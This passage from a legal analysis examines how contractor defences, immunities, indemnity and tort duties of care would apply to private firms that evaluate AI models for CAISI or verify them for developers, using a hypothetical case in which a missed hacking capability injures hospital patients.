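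His argument about war does little to help an evaluator that tests a commercial model before its release, but his practical worries are much more relevant. The hospital's patients cannot easily sue CAISI, so an evaluator would have good reason to blame CAISI's protocol, and its lawyers would want to question the officials who wrote it. The majority was prepared to accept those consequences even on a battlefield.

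Thomas also relied on the Army's report blaming Fluor, which Fluor did not contest. If CAISI investigated a missed danger and concluded that the evaluator had departed from the protocol, the evaluator would find it very hard to raise this defence.

The ruling leaves some doubt about whether the Boyle defence covers evaluators that write their own plans. *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, criticises the majority for describing the defence as covering only what the government directs, when the 1988 ruling also covered specifications that officials merely reviewed and approved. Some sentences in the opinion support that criticism, but the majority's stated holding concerns conduct that the government "neither ordered nor authorized", and the government has authorised a plan that it approved.

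*Hudgens* probably survives as well, because DynCorp had followed its instructions and Fluor allegedly had not. However, Thomas noted that the 1988 case concerned a purchase rather than a service, and cited a 2008 Defense Department notice that service contractors should not expect the defence. Appeals court rulings that shielded contractors simply for working under military command are less likely to survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists the D.C., Third and Fourth Circuits among the courts that issued them.

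### What the government buys when it buys a test

Anyone can compare a hatch with its drawing and see whether it opens outward as specified. A test report is a judgment that CAISI can't specify in advance, because it needs the test to learn the answer. An evaluator can therefore conform only to a procedure, which makes the inspectors in *Hudgens* a better comparison than Sikorsky. How far the procedure protects the report depends on how it turns scores into a verdict. The verdict follows from CAISI's instructions if CAISI supplies a formula, but it is the evaluator's own if the evaluator has to read the logs and decide whether a near miss counts as a success.

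The Navy also lost nothing by closely supervising Sikorsky while it built the helicopter. But someone who hires an outside tester usually wants a second opinion, and each instruction makes that opinion less independent. An evaluator that runs only the tests CAISI thought of will mostly find the dangers CAISI thought of. Close direction also hurts the evaluator's reputation, because the emails that prove federal direction to a judge would also be the best evidence for a critic who says the evaluator was never independent.

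An approved aircraft part changes little apart from wear, but a cyber test can become outdated within months, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and equip them with tools. NIST's agreement with the five chemical and biological evaluators can run for five years, and an order that specified every tool in the first year could be nearly useless by the third. *Hudgens* suggests that a contractor may safely follow an outdated procedure if the agency knows about the problem, but the evaluator's duty to warn makes this difficult. An evaluator works for several clients, so it may well learn before CAISI does that, for example, longer runs reveal much more ability. If it doesn't tell CAISI, it loses the defence. But it may have learned this while testing another developer's unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement that forbids it to tell anyone. Evaluators should ask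 in advance for an exception to those agreements.

The government also does not always pay the evaluator. Scalia's argument that liability would raise the government's prices does not fit OpenMined, which CAISI does not pay, although OpenMined could still refuse to take part. A licensed verifier paid by the developer has a weaker claim to protection, since the government is not its customer. Scalia distinguished an earlier case about an air crash blamed on birds from a rubbish dump beside a county airport. In return for a federal grant, the county had promised to keep the surrounding land suitable for flying. The Court let state law decide whether private parties could sue over the broken promise, because the federal interest was too remote. The federal interest in a contract between an AI developer and its auditor is even more remote.

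Finally, the people injured are strangers. Boyle was a Marine flying a military helicopter, and his commanders could in principle have warned him about the hatch, but nobody could have warned the hospital's patients. This difference matters a great deal to whether the evaluator owed the patients a duty of care. It matters less to the defence, because Scalia said the defence would also stop civilians from suing over the noise of fighter jets. The result is also harsher for the patients, because families of service members can usually claim federal death benefits, and there is no equivalent for people injured because a hospital's computers went down.

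### Freedom and protection

An order to find out whether a model can break into a company network is much like the order for an air conditioner, because it specifies the result and leaves the method open. If the firm picks poor tools, it can be liable under state law, because that liability wouldn't contradict anything CAISI decided. An evaluator with more freedom has a weaker defence, and agencies give the most freedom to the evaluators whose judgment they most want.

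The best reply is that an agency can specify the test and leave only its execution to the evaluator. CAISI would choose the tasks, tools, number of attempts, time limits and scoring rule. The evaluator would run the test and could reach whatever result the rule produced, so CAISI would control the method but not the result.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Patricia LaCourse v. Defense Support Services LLC* (2020) shows how strongly the government contractor defence can protect a contractor that follows the government's procedures. A retired Air Force officer died when his F-16 crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. The jet had developed a string of faults over the previous two months, and his widow argued that the contractor's mechanics should have looked for an underlying problem in its hydraulics. The court said this was relevant to whether the mechanics were negligent, but the defence depended only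 on whether they had broken the Air Force's procedures. Some of the rules she cited allowed the mechanics to ground the aircraft but did not require it, so the mechanics had not broken them.

In the hospital case, the evaluator that kept to CAISI's one-hour limit could rely on this reasoning, at least in the Eleventh Circuit, without having to prove that an hour was enough.

That is a lot of protection, but it gives testers a reason not to go beyond the protocol. Suppose the model is one step from taking over the test network when the allotted hour runs out. A curious tester would let it continue, but one worried about lawsuits would stop the test because the protocol does not provide for extra time. The duty to warn does not help if the evaluator stops before seeing the danger.

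Running a model test also takes more judgment than the word "execution" suggests. Someone has to decide whether to count an attempt that failed because a tool crashed, or whether to rephrase a request that the model refused. A protocol cannot cover every such choice, and the evaluator is responsible for the ones it makes itself. CAISI would also need skilled people to write detailed protocols, and a shortage of such people is one reason to hire evaluators.

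A more workable arrangement is for the evaluator to propose the method and for CAISI to approve it, along with any changes as the work goes on. Scalia's opinion allows this, provided that officials do more than sign. DynCorp's position was so strong because the Army had considered the stricter checks and could explain why it had rejected them. Similarly, running five attempts per task is a federal decision if CAISI's files show that its staff discussed fifty and chose five to save money, but it is the evaluator's decision if the number never came up. The dilemma is therefore real but smaller than it first looks, because an evaluator can keep most of its independence if it gives up only the freedom to change the method without asking.

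No approval would help the evaluator that skipped a required test. *Hencely* rules out the defence for a contractor that departed from its instructions.

### Getting someone else to pay

An evaluator that can't count on a defence can try to get a promise of payment instead. The lawsuit can still go ahead, but the promise changes who bears the loss. Unlike immunity, it leaves the patients with someone to collect from.

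The federal government's usual promise to cover a contractor's liability is a standard insurance clause, 52.228-7 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. Agencies generally include it in cost-reimbursement contracts, under which they pay the contractor's allowable costs. The contractor must carry workers' compensation, general liability cover and any other insurance the contracting officer requires, and the agency reimburses a fair share of the premiums. If someone wins a judgment for death, injury or property damage arising from the work, the insurer pays first, and the agency reimburses the contractor for what the insurance did not cover, even if the contractor was negligent. The same applies to settlements the government has approved.

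The agency pays only if it has appropriated money available when the claim falls due, and a mass-injury judgment could far exceed what CAISI has. The agency does not pay if the contractor failed to buy the required insurance, or if the contractor's managers acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct. An evaluator that ran out of time and forgot a test might still be covered, but one whose managers knew about the omission and reported a clean result probably would not. The clause also does not cover purely financial harm, such as a developer's lost sales after a mistaken finding of danger.

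Many evaluators may not have the clause. NIST pays Analygence by the labour hour, and the standard rule does not require the clause for that kind of order. Such a firm has to include the cost of insurance in its hourly rate or negotiate for more. It should also read its policies closely, because general liability policies for consultants often exclude professional mistakes, while professional liability policies often exclude bodily injury. Neither might cover a negligent test that leads to injured patients.

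Miller & Chevalier advise military contractors to ask insurers what extra cover would cost and to discuss with contracting officers how the government might pay for it. For unusually hazardous work that insurers won't cover, they suggest asking for indemnity, a promise to pay someone's losses, under Public Law 85-804. This 1958 statute lets the President authorise agencies to make exceptional contracts that would help national defence. Agencies can then promise more money than Congress has appropriated, which they normally may not do. The evaluator's insurer would pay first, and taxpayers would pay the rest, with no fixed limit.

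The Commerce Department is among the agencies that can use this power, but the Secretary has to approve the indemnity, and the contract has to define the hazardous risk. Agencies have mainly used it for things like missiles, nuclear materials and vaccines against biological weapons. An evaluator handling dangerous pathogens would have a reasonable case for indemnity, and so might one holding a powerful model with its safeguards removed. It would be harder to persuade a Secretary that writing a report is unusually hazardous, even though the hospital's patients are injured because the report is mistaken.

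An evaluator should get any government promise to cover its liability in writing before it starts work. Two chemical companies that made Agent Orange for the military asked the government to reimburse them for the cost of defending and settling veterans' claims. They argued that the government had implicitly agreed to cover them because it had compelled them to make the chemical to its specifications. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), partly because federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to pay.

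Evaluators with unpaid research agreements have the least protection. Because the agency cannot give its partner money, it has little ability to promise to pay the partner's legal bills. Federal laboratories' standard agreements also tend to disclaim any warranty, and many require the private partner to cover the government's losses from the partner's use of the results. So if the patients won against a nonprofit in OpenMined's position, the nonprofit and its insurer would pay, and the nonprofit might also have to reimburse the government.

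An evaluator may still have the *Boyle* defence even if its contract makes it responsible for its own negligence. The Air Force's contract in *LaCourse* had such a clause, and the Eleventh Circuit read it as dividing responsibility between the contractor and the Air Force, without giving any rights to the widow who sued.

A verifier that works for a developer can ask the developer for indemnity instead. The developer profits from the model and can usually afford to indemnify the verifier. But a verifier that knows its client will pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them, and after a disaster it depends on the client being willing and able to pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission has long held that a financial auditor is not independent if the company it audits has agreed to indemnify it for its own negligence. Legislators who want developers to pay for their own verifiers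 will have to decide whether to adopt the same rule. If they do, small verifiers may struggle to find insurance.

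## When courts treat a private body as doing the government's job

The Yearsley and Boyle defences depend on what the government told a contractor to do. Courts also protect some private people because of the kind of work they do, even when no instruction covered the conduct in dispute. This protection is an immunity from suit, not a merits defence. Most of the leading cases protected someone who had raised an alarm and was then sued by the person they had accused. Evaluators can therefore rely on these cases much more easily in a suit by a developer than in one by the hospital's patients.

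### Prison guards and an outside investigator

Qualified immunity mostly comes up under Section 1983, an 1871 civil-rights law that lets people sue anyone who violates their federal rights while using state authority. The law doesn't help the hospital's patients, who allege ordinary negligence, but it might help a developer. For example, if a state hired an evaluator to inspect a developer's systems and the evaluator copied files the state had no authority to see, the developer could sue, claiming an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The evaluator would then want the same immunity as a state inspector.

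In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), two guards employed by a private prison company sought the qualified immunity that state guards could have claimed. Ronnie Lee McKnight, a prisoner in Tennessee, said they had hurt him by putting him in extremely tight restraints. Justice Breyer, writing for five justices, asked whether there was a firmly rooted tradition of immunity for people in the guards' position, and whether the purposes of immunity called for it.

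The history did not support immunity for the guards, because in the 19th century several states leased whole prisons to private businesses, and prisoners sued those businesses and sometimes won. Breyer identified three purposes of immunity: to keep officials from becoming timid, to avoid discouraging talented people from public service, and to spare officials the distraction of lawsuits. He thought competition would keep private guards from becoming timid, since a company whose guards are too rough pays damages and becomes expensive, while one whose guards are too soft loses its contract to a rival with a better record. Insurance and higher pay could help companies recruit talented people, and distraction alone was not enough to justify immunity.

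Justice Scalia, dissenting for four justices, argued that immunity should depend on the work being done, and that private guards did exactly the same work as public ones. He also thought it fanciful to speak of a market when officials are the only buyers and spend other people's money. Short of a riot, he wrote, officials would choose contractors on price, and the cheapest would be the company whose guards avoided lawsuits by doing less.

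Scalia's criticism of the market argument is stronger for AI testing than for prisons. A prison riot is obvious, but a capability that a tester missed may stay hidden for years, so an agency may be unable to tell a good tester from one that is merely cheap. This doesn't justify immunity, though, because a tester that nobody can check may need the threat of lawsuits more than a prison company does.

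Breyer limited the ruling to a firm that takes on a long administrative task for profit, with little supervision. He set aside the case of an individual who works briefly with a government body, helps it with an essential activity or acts under close supervision. Fifteen years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided such a case in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce relied on in its brief for GEO. A city suspected that a firefighter on sick leave was doing building work at home, and Steve Filarsky, a lawyer with 29 years' experience of employment matters, helped it investigate. Filarsky prepared an order, which the fire chief signed, telling the firefighter to bring some unused rolls of insulation out of his house. The firefighter sued, and the appeals court granted immunity to the fire officials but not to Filarsky.

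The justices unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Roberts explained that in 1871 part-time and temporary helpers did much of the government's work, and the common law protected them as it protected officials. Abraham Lincoln, for example, accepted several appointments as a prosecutor. Roberts also worried about drawing lines between kinds of helper, such as deciding whether Filarsky would count as an employee if he spent half his time on city work.

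In *A presumption of qualified immunity for private actors*, Joondeph read the ruling as creating something close to that presumption. Nahmod (2012) also thought the opinion broad, but pointed to Justice Sotomayor's warning that not everyone who works for the government can claim the immunity, and that courts should decide such cases as they arise.

An expert whom a state agency retains for a single assessment, and who works beside its staff, resembles the private lawyer in Filarsky. A company that holds a multi-year licence, runs its own audits and competes for customers is closer to the prison firm in Richardson. Most licensed verifiers would be companies of this second kind, and companies may not be able to claim qualified immunity at all.

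Courts seldom have to decide whether a firm that tests for CAISI is doing the government's job. Section 1983 does not cover people using federal authority, and in 2001 the Supreme Court held that the nearest federal equivalent does not allow damages suits against private companies.

### The rule Congress replaced for federal employees

Official immunity is the relevant protection against negligence and defamation claims under state law. Its modern form comes from *Westfall v. Erwin* (1988), in which a warehouse worker at an Army depot in Alabama inhaled dust from toxic soda ash and burned his eyes and throat. He sued his supervisors, who were federal employees. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they were immune only if they had acted within their duties and had used discretion. The immunity is meant to keep fear of lawsuits from distorting officials' decisions, so it does not cover actions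 that leave them no choice.

The supervisors argued that even a small element of choice should be enough for immunity. The Court disagreed, because almost everything an official does involves some choice. It told judges to ask whether the immunity's contribution to effective government would outweigh the harm to the people injured, and it put the burden of proof on the defendant. It also invited Congress to write a better rule.

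Since a 1988 statute, federal employees have not had to show that they used discretion to get immunity. The statute left out contractors, and appeals courts kept applying the old test to them. So a contractor who misreads a log in a CAISI test still has to show that reading it was a discretionary governmental function and that immunity would do more good than harm.

### Contractors that passed on bad news

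The Fourth Circuit's *Mangold v. Analytic Services, Incorporated* (1996) involved ANSER, a contractor that supplied engineering and analysis to the Air Force. An Air Force colonel had pressed ANSER to hire an unqualified friend of his wife's. When ANSER refused, he cancelled his team's request for its services. Air Force investigators later questioned ANSER's executives, who described the episode and handed over the colonel's answering-machine messages. The colonel and his wife sued for $20 million, alleging that the executives had made up the charges.

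Two of the three judges held that ANSER was immune. They reasoned that it is a "small step" from protecting a function when an official performs it to protecting it when the government delegates it to a contractor. Because ANSER had answered an investigator's questions rather than conducted the investigation, they also relied on the old rule that witnesses cannot be sued over their testimony. They protected only statements made in response to official questions, whether or not the statements were true. Judge Michael thought even this protection was too broad, since nothing had compelled ANSER to report misconduct.

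In *Pani v. Empire Blue Cross Blue Shield* (1998), an insurer that processed Medicare claims for the government reported that a neurosurgeon seemed to be billing for procedures he had not performed. The judge convicted him of ten of the 122 offences charged and, in acquitting him of the rest, remarked that the insurer should have found out more about what it was approving. The surgeon sued the insurer for $10 million. The Second Circuit held that the insurer was immune for investigating and reporting possible fraud, because it performed those duties for the government. The court did not decide whether the insurer would be immune for assigning the wrong billing code, because the surgeon's complaint had not raised that issue. The Third Circuit has since held that Medicare contractors are immune from such claims as if they were federal officers or employees.

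The most revealing case for AI evaluators is the Second Circuit's *Murray v. Northrop Grumman Information Technology, Inc* (2006). Congress had created a visa programme for young people from parts of Ireland affected by sectarian violence, and Northrop Grumman's subsidiary ran it day to day. Two participants, James Murray and Ruth Gould, worked at a hang-gliding school in Las Vegas and complained that the owner had stopped paying them and giving them work. The owner then told the company, five months after the September 11 attacks, that they had never worked for him, that they held anti-American views, and that Murray was getting a pilot's licence so he could open a business in Yemen.

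The company passed the accusations to the State Department and the immigration service, noting that its own records gave no reason to believe the ones about Murray and Gould's employment. Immigration officers detained the two and had them removed from the country. Murray and Gould sued the company for, among other things, failing to check the accusations before passing them on.

The judges held that the company was immune. Its contract duties included reporting to the agencies, and no rule specified how to handle an allegation of this kind, so passing it on was a discretionary act. They thought society would rather have such a company report too readily than too slowly, because the agencies can investigate. They added that a negligence claim would be "far more compelling" if the company had kept quiet and people had died in a terrorist attack.

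The hospital case resembles the situation in that remark, where the evaluator told CAISI that there was nothing to worry about and people got hurt. Courts in these cases reason that a contractor afraid of lawsuits will keep bad news to itself, and immunity is supposed to prevent such false assurances of safety.

Immunity is a much better fit for a developer's suit over a false alarm. Suppose the evaluator tells CAISI that a model crosses the danger threshold, CAISI passes the finding to other agencies, and they cancel their orders for the model. The evaluator turns out to have misread its logs, and the developer sues for defamation and lost sales. The evaluator was performing a delegated task, exercising judgment and sending security information to the agency that had asked for it. It would have a strong claim to immunity in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and probably also in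 the Fourth, which covers Maryland and Virginia.

The protection would probably not cover an evaluator that publishes its results in a blog post or briefs a journalist, because it would not be reporting to the government. In *Mangold* the judges contrasted ANSER's answers with a letter that another contractor had sent to a different agency without being asked, for which a trial judge had refused immunity. This is awkward for nonprofits that value their freedom to publish, because publication may do the public more good than a confidential memo but leaves them more exposed to liability.

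Two later cases show how far this protection extends within the government. *No Defamation Liability for Statements made to FBI During Background Check*, by Virginia Defamation Lawyer, reports that supervisors at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies, relied on *Mangold* and escaped liability. A man the FBI had declined to hire had sued them over what they told its background investigators. *Ostrzenski v. Seigel* (1999), described in LSU Law Center's *Liability of State Contractors*, is a closer match for AI evaluation because the defendant had judged someone's competence for a regulator, much as an evaluator judges a model. The Fourth Circuit protected him, a doctor who had reviewed another doctor's work at Maryland's request. But as in the MITRE case, the person who sued was the one being assessed, not a third party such as a patient.

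### When the government has merely gone into business

Other courts look more closely at whether the work is governmental. In the Fifth Circuit's *Houston Community Hospital v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas* (2007), a hospital had phoned an insurer to ask whether three federal employees were covered. The hospital said the insurer had promised to pay 70% or all of the cost. The insurer later paid about $8,700 on each of the bills, which ranged from about $50,000 to $89,000. When the hospital sued, the insurer claimed official immunity because it was running the government's health plan for federal workers.

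The judges refused to treat the firm as doing the government's job. In their view, Congress had decided to enter the insurance business rather than hand over a government function, and a private firm does not govern anyone when it does for the government what insurers do for everybody else. The firm also worked for profit and competed for customers.

The complaint in that case was that somebody had relied on a careless assurance, which makes it a closer parallel to a mistaken test report than any of the cases that granted immunity. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the hospital case would argue that software companies, banks and the developers themselves all buy security tests, and that CAISI is just another buyer. The evaluator would answer that ordinary customers buy tests to protect their own systems, whereas CAISI buys them to learn whether a product threatens the country. That answer is good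 for a test based on classified intelligence about what hostile states can already do, but weaker for a standard set of hacking exercises that the evaluator also sells to developers.

The government's position on whether a contractor is its agent can shift with its interests. In *Group Health Inc. v. Blue Cross Ass'n*, it argued that Medicare's payment contractors were its agents and therefore immune. In a related suit that sought to make the government pay for the contractors' actions, it argued that they were not its agents. The Second Circuit noticed the contradiction but held that it was too early to hear the appeal. If the government took both positions in the hospital case and won each time, the patients would lose out.

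### What the GEO ruling does to these cases

*GEO Group v. Menocal* concerned only the Yearsley defence, so *Mangold*, *Pani* and *Murray* still bind the lower courts in their regions. The protection those cases recognise also meets Justice Kagan's test for an immunity, because it covers contractors whose conduct may have been wrongful. This suggests that an evaluator denied official immunity can still appeal before trial. The Fifth Circuit allows such an appeal only if the claim to immunity is substantial, and it dismissed the insurer's appeal in the Houston case because the claim was not.

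The reasoning behind the cases has weakened, though. *Mangold* cited *Boyle* and *Yearsley* to show that contractor immunity was not new. But after *GEO*, *Yearsley* is not an immunity, and *Boyle* expressly declined to extend official immunity to contractors. *GEO* also revived older rulings that government agents could not claim the sovereign's protection. A plaintiff can now argue that the appeals courts based the doctrine on two cases that do not support it.

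The evaluator can reply that official immunity protects individuals doing certain jobs, rather than the sovereign itself. *Filarsky* confirms that private people may have this immunity. The argument works well for the individual tester but less well for the company, which is usually the defendant with money.

*Hencely*, the ruling on the bombing at Bagram, could also weaken this immunity. In a footnote, the Fifth Circuit described the *Westfall* doctrine as a form of preemption, since it displaces state injury law to protect federal interests. If that is right, Justice Thomas's statement that states may generally regulate contractors unless Congress provides otherwise also applies to the doctrine. *Mangold* would probably survive in some form, because it rests partly on witness immunity, which private people have always had. *Murray* is more vulnerable because no statute gave the company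 immunity and the judges relied mostly on their own view of good policy.

### Stock exchanges and their advertisements

The broadest immunity for private regulators is in the securities industry. Stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations, as was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which policed brokers until a successor body took over in 2007. Such organisations write rules for their members, investigate members and punish them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

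In *D'Alessio v. New York Stock Exchange* (2001), a floor broker lost his place on the exchange after prosecutors accused him of illegal trading. He sued the exchange, alleging that it had misled brokers about what the law allowed and then given false information to the authorities. The Second Circuit held that the exchange was absolutely immune. It reasoned that the exchange acts in place of the SEC when it interprets securities law for its members and monitors their compliance, and the SEC could not have been sued for doing the same.

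In *Weissman v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (2007), an investor had lost money on shares in WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He sued NASD and its Nasdaq stock market over advertisements that had promoted the company. The Eleventh Circuit refused immunity because Nasdaq was acting as a business trying to attract trading, a role no statute had delegated to it on the government's behalf. The court said the test was the objective nature of the activity, not the organisation's motive. The Second Circuit applied a similar test in 2017, when it let investors sue several exchanges for selling faster data feeds to high-speed traders, because the exchanges sold the feeds as market operators rather than as regulators.

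This line suits AI evaluators that have more than one source of income. A licensed verifier might also sell advice on how to pass an audit, or let developers display its badge in their marketing. Under *Weissman*, the advice and the badge would not be protected, even if the verdict sent to the regulator was. The line is harder to apply when one document serves both purposes, such as a report that a verifier files with the regulator and a developer quotes in its advertisements. A court would probably look at which use the plaintiff is complaining about, so a careful verifier would keep its regulatory reports separate from marketing material.

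No evaluator can claim this immunity yet, because it depends on a statute that delegates authority to the private body. In the Houston case, the Fifth Circuit refused to protect the insurer, although it had protected NASD in 1985. It explained that Congress had given NASD itself the power to enforce the law, but had given authority over the employees' health plan to the federal personnel office, which then bought insurance. A licensing law could delegate authority to verifiers, as Congress did with NASD, or leave it all with the agency, in which case licensed verifiers would resemble the insurer.

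### The ferry and the ship certifier

A certifier paid by its client has made the same claim in a court outside the United States. In February 2006 the *Al Salam Boccaccio '98*, a ferry sailing under Panama's flag, sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. Rina, an Italian company, had inspected and certified the ship on Panama's behalf. Relatives and survivors sued Rina in Genoa, arguing that its careless work had caused the disaster. Rina answered that it had acted for Panama and shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts.

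In *LG v Rina* (2020), the EU Court of Justice asked whether Rina had used public powers, meaning powers beyond those that private parties have in dealing with each other. It held that acting on a state's behalf was not enough. The judges thought Rina had probably not used public powers, but left the Italian court to confirm this. The shipowner had hired and paid Rina under a commercial contract, and Rina checked whether the ship met technical requirements set by Panama. The law prohibited a ship from sailing without a certificate, and Rina had no power of its own to forbid it.

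American courts need not follow this ruling, which decided only whether the Italian court could hear the case, not whether Rina was to blame. But it is a serious warning to licensed verifiers, whose position would be almost identical. A verifier could argue that its test involves more judgment than checking a hull against a rulebook, because AI has no settled rulebook. That might help a little under the EU court's reasoning, which relied on Panama having kept the power to choose and interpret the requirements. A verifier that wrote its own standard and could block a model's launch would look more like a public authority.

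### The price of being the government

A private body that persuades a court it is doing the government's job may also have to accept the government's duties. The Constitution restrains governments, and it restrains private companies only when they count as state actors. A verifier that counted as a state actor might have to give a developer notice and a hearing before withdrawing approval, and it could not punish the developer for criticising it.

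*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) makes it unlikely that courts will treat most evaluators as state actors. New York City had chosen a nonprofit to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The nonprofit broadcast two producers' film criticising it, then suspended them, and they sued under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the nonprofit was not a state actor. A private body becomes one by performing a function that only governments have traditionally performed, such as running elections, but the Court said very few functions qualify. It can also become one if the government compels its conduct or acts jointly with it. A government contract or licence is not enough.

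Private laboratories have tested products for over a century, so testing a model is not an exclusive government function. An evaluator is more likely to be treated as a state actor because it acted jointly with officials. If state officials and a contracted evaluator together demanded a developer's internal records, for example, the evaluator might well become a state actor for that purpose. It could then be sued under Section 1983, and it would need the qualified immunity that Filarsky won only in that situation.

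Courts use different tests for immunity and for constitutional duties. They have given the securities regulators absolute immunity while usually holding that they are not state actors, so a broker may be unable to sue them for damages or claim that they violated its constitutional rights. If Congress gave AI verifiers the same protection, developers would have good reason to complain, but they might have another argument. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped NASD's successor from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably does not let a private body use government power without supervision. A verifier whose decisions were final could face the same objection. Yet that finality would also best support its argument for having lawsuits against it heard in federal court, as it might have for the aircraft certifiers.

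### Running the test, judging the result, deciding on release

Courts would treat different parts of an evaluator's work differently. Running a test is the least governmental part. The evaluator loads the model, gives it the tasks and records what happens, which private firms routinely do for private customers. If CAISI's protocol specifies each step, the evaluator exercises no discretion that *Westfall* could protect, so it has to rely on the Yearsley defence that it followed its instructions.

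A private evaluator has its strongest claim to official immunity when it judges test results for an agency. It has to decide whether a string of near misses means that a model is dangerous, and the agency needs a candid answer. The claim is weaker when the evaluator publishes its judgment instead of reporting to the agency, and weakest when it reports to the developer that is paying it.

Deciding whether to release a model would be the most governmental task if a government had the power to stop the release. CAISI has no such power, so an evaluator that tells a developer to go ahead is giving business advice. If a law let a regulator block dangerous models and passed part of that power to verifiers, their legal position would be similar to that of stock exchanges. They would have a strong claim to immunity and would face the constitutional objections that come with that position.

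In the hospital case, the evaluator was judging a result for CAISI, but whether official immunity helps depends on how the evaluation went wrong. If the evaluator followed the protocol and the one-hour limit hid the danger, official immunity adds nothing, since CAISI chose the limit. If the evaluator left out the simulated intrusion, immunity fails because it had no discretion to do so. Official immunity might help only if the evaluator itself chose to use five tries and basic tools, which is also where the Yearsley and Boyle defenses are doubtful. An evaluator should therefore plead official immunity alongside them.

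The evaluator would still probably be denied immunity. Setting the number of tries looks more like a technician's choice than a decision about public policy, and the Supreme Court has said that a little discretion is not enough. The court would also have to weigh the harm to individuals. In *Murray*, the judges could point out that the plaintiffs might still sue the man who had accused them or the agencies that had locked them up. The hospital's injured patients have no criminal to sue and very little chance of winning against the United States.

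## What inspectors and certifiers owe to people who are harmed

An immunity matters only to a defendant who would otherwise be liable. In the hospital case, the evaluator would therefore first argue that it owed the patients no duty of care. If the judge agreed, the evaluator would win under state law without needing any of the federal defences.

American courts once held that a careless supplier was liable only to the customer it had a contract with. New York's highest court broke with that rule in 1916, when it let a man sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Manufacturers now owe a duty of care to almost anyone their products could foreseeably injure. The law on testers is less settled, partly because a tester that misses a defect leaves the product as dangerous as it was.

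### The rule on protecting strangers

The usual starting point is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that many state courts follow, though it does not bind them. It covers anyone who provides a service to one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect somebody else. If the provider is careless and the other person suffers physical harm, the provider is liable when at least one of these conditions holds:

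- Increased risk: the carelessness made the harm more likely.
- Assumed duty: the provider took on a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
- Reliance: the harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

The patients could use the rule because they suffered physical harm, but the hospital could not use it to recover the income it lost while its computers were down.

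Whether a careless test increases risk depends on the comparison. It leaves people in more danger than a careful test would have, but usually in no more danger than no test would have. The Third Circuit made the comparison with no test in 1982, in a suit against the Coast Guard over a tanker explosion, and required some material change in the circumstances. On that reading, an evaluator that overlooks a model's hacking ability has not increased the risk, so the patients must meet one of the other conditions.

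The assumed-duty condition is a poor fit for a contracted evaluator, because CAISI probably owes the patients no duty that an evaluator could take on. The condition might apply to a licensed verifier that does all of a developer's safety testing. But many courts apply it only when the provider replaces the client's own efforts, and a verifier does not do that if the developer also runs its own tests. Most claims against evaluators would therefore depend on reliance.

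### Who relied on the tester

In January 1963 a fire extinguisher exploded at an apartment complex in Arlington, Virginia, and injured Allen Hempstead, an employee who was helping to put out a fire. He sued the manufacturer and Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), the nonprofit that had tested the design and let the manufacturer put UL's name on the label next to the word "Inspected". UL argued that it had not made or sold the extinguisher and had no contract with him. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware rejected that argument. The judge could find no earlier decision on a testing company's liability, but he predicted that Virginia's courts would follow section 324A. He ordered a trial without deciding whether UL had been careless.

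He based his ruling on increased risk and compared UL's approval with a careful one, so courts that use the Third Circuit's comparison would reject his reasoning. But the facts of the case would also support a claim based on reliance. Arlington's fire code required extinguishers in apartment buildings and let the county's fire official accept any model that a recognised laboratory had listed, so UL's approval had replaced the official's own check.

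A tester's duty covers only the job it took on. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), a California Court of Appeal case, UL was sued by the family of a man who had repaired small appliances and died of an asbestos-related cancer. The family argued that UL, by certifying the appliances as safe, had undertaken to protect him from asbestos. UL won because it had never undertaken to test for cancer risks. Likewise, an evaluator hired to measure hacking ability should not be liable when somebody uses the model it tested to make a pathogen.

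This gives evaluators a strong reason to write down what they did not check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, and it can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The paper also calls for findings to state the assumptions they rest on. These proposals are meant to make audits trustworthy, but a court would probably also read the stated level and assumptions as the limits of the auditor's undertaking.

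The most worrying precedent for evaluators is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). William Snyder contracted HIV from platelets he received during heart surgery in August 1984. No direct test for the virus was available, but blood banks could have screened donors for hepatitis B antibodies, which many people at high risk of HIV also carried. The association, which set standards for blood banks and inspected them, had refused to recommend that screening. A jury found it negligent and 30% responsible for $1.35 million in losses, so its share was $405,000.

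The association had never handled the blood or dealt with Snyder, but the court held that it owed him a duty because it had spent years persuading hospitals, blood banks and patients to rely on its standards. One blood bank's director called them "basically the Bible of the blood center". New Jersey's health department accepted the association's inspection reports in place of its own when it renewed licences. The association argued that the science had been unsettled in 1984, but the court required only that the danger be foreseeable, not proven.

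A California court considered the same association's conduct in the same period and held that it owed no duty to another infected patient. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), the California judges did not use section 324A and instead weighed several factors, including how foreseeable the harm was and the burden a duty would place on the community. They thought foreseeability was the plaintiff's weakest point, though the New Jersey court had found it easily. An evaluator's liability could therefore depend as much on which state the hospital is in as on what the evaluator did.

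No AI evaluator has the influence that the blood banks' association had in 1984. METR, which publishes widely read reports, is closer to that position than a firm that sends a confidential score to CAISI. If states begin to accept a verifier's report in place of their own inspection, as New Jersey did with the association's, the verifier will find it hard to deny that people relied on its report.

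### The association's failed claim to immunity

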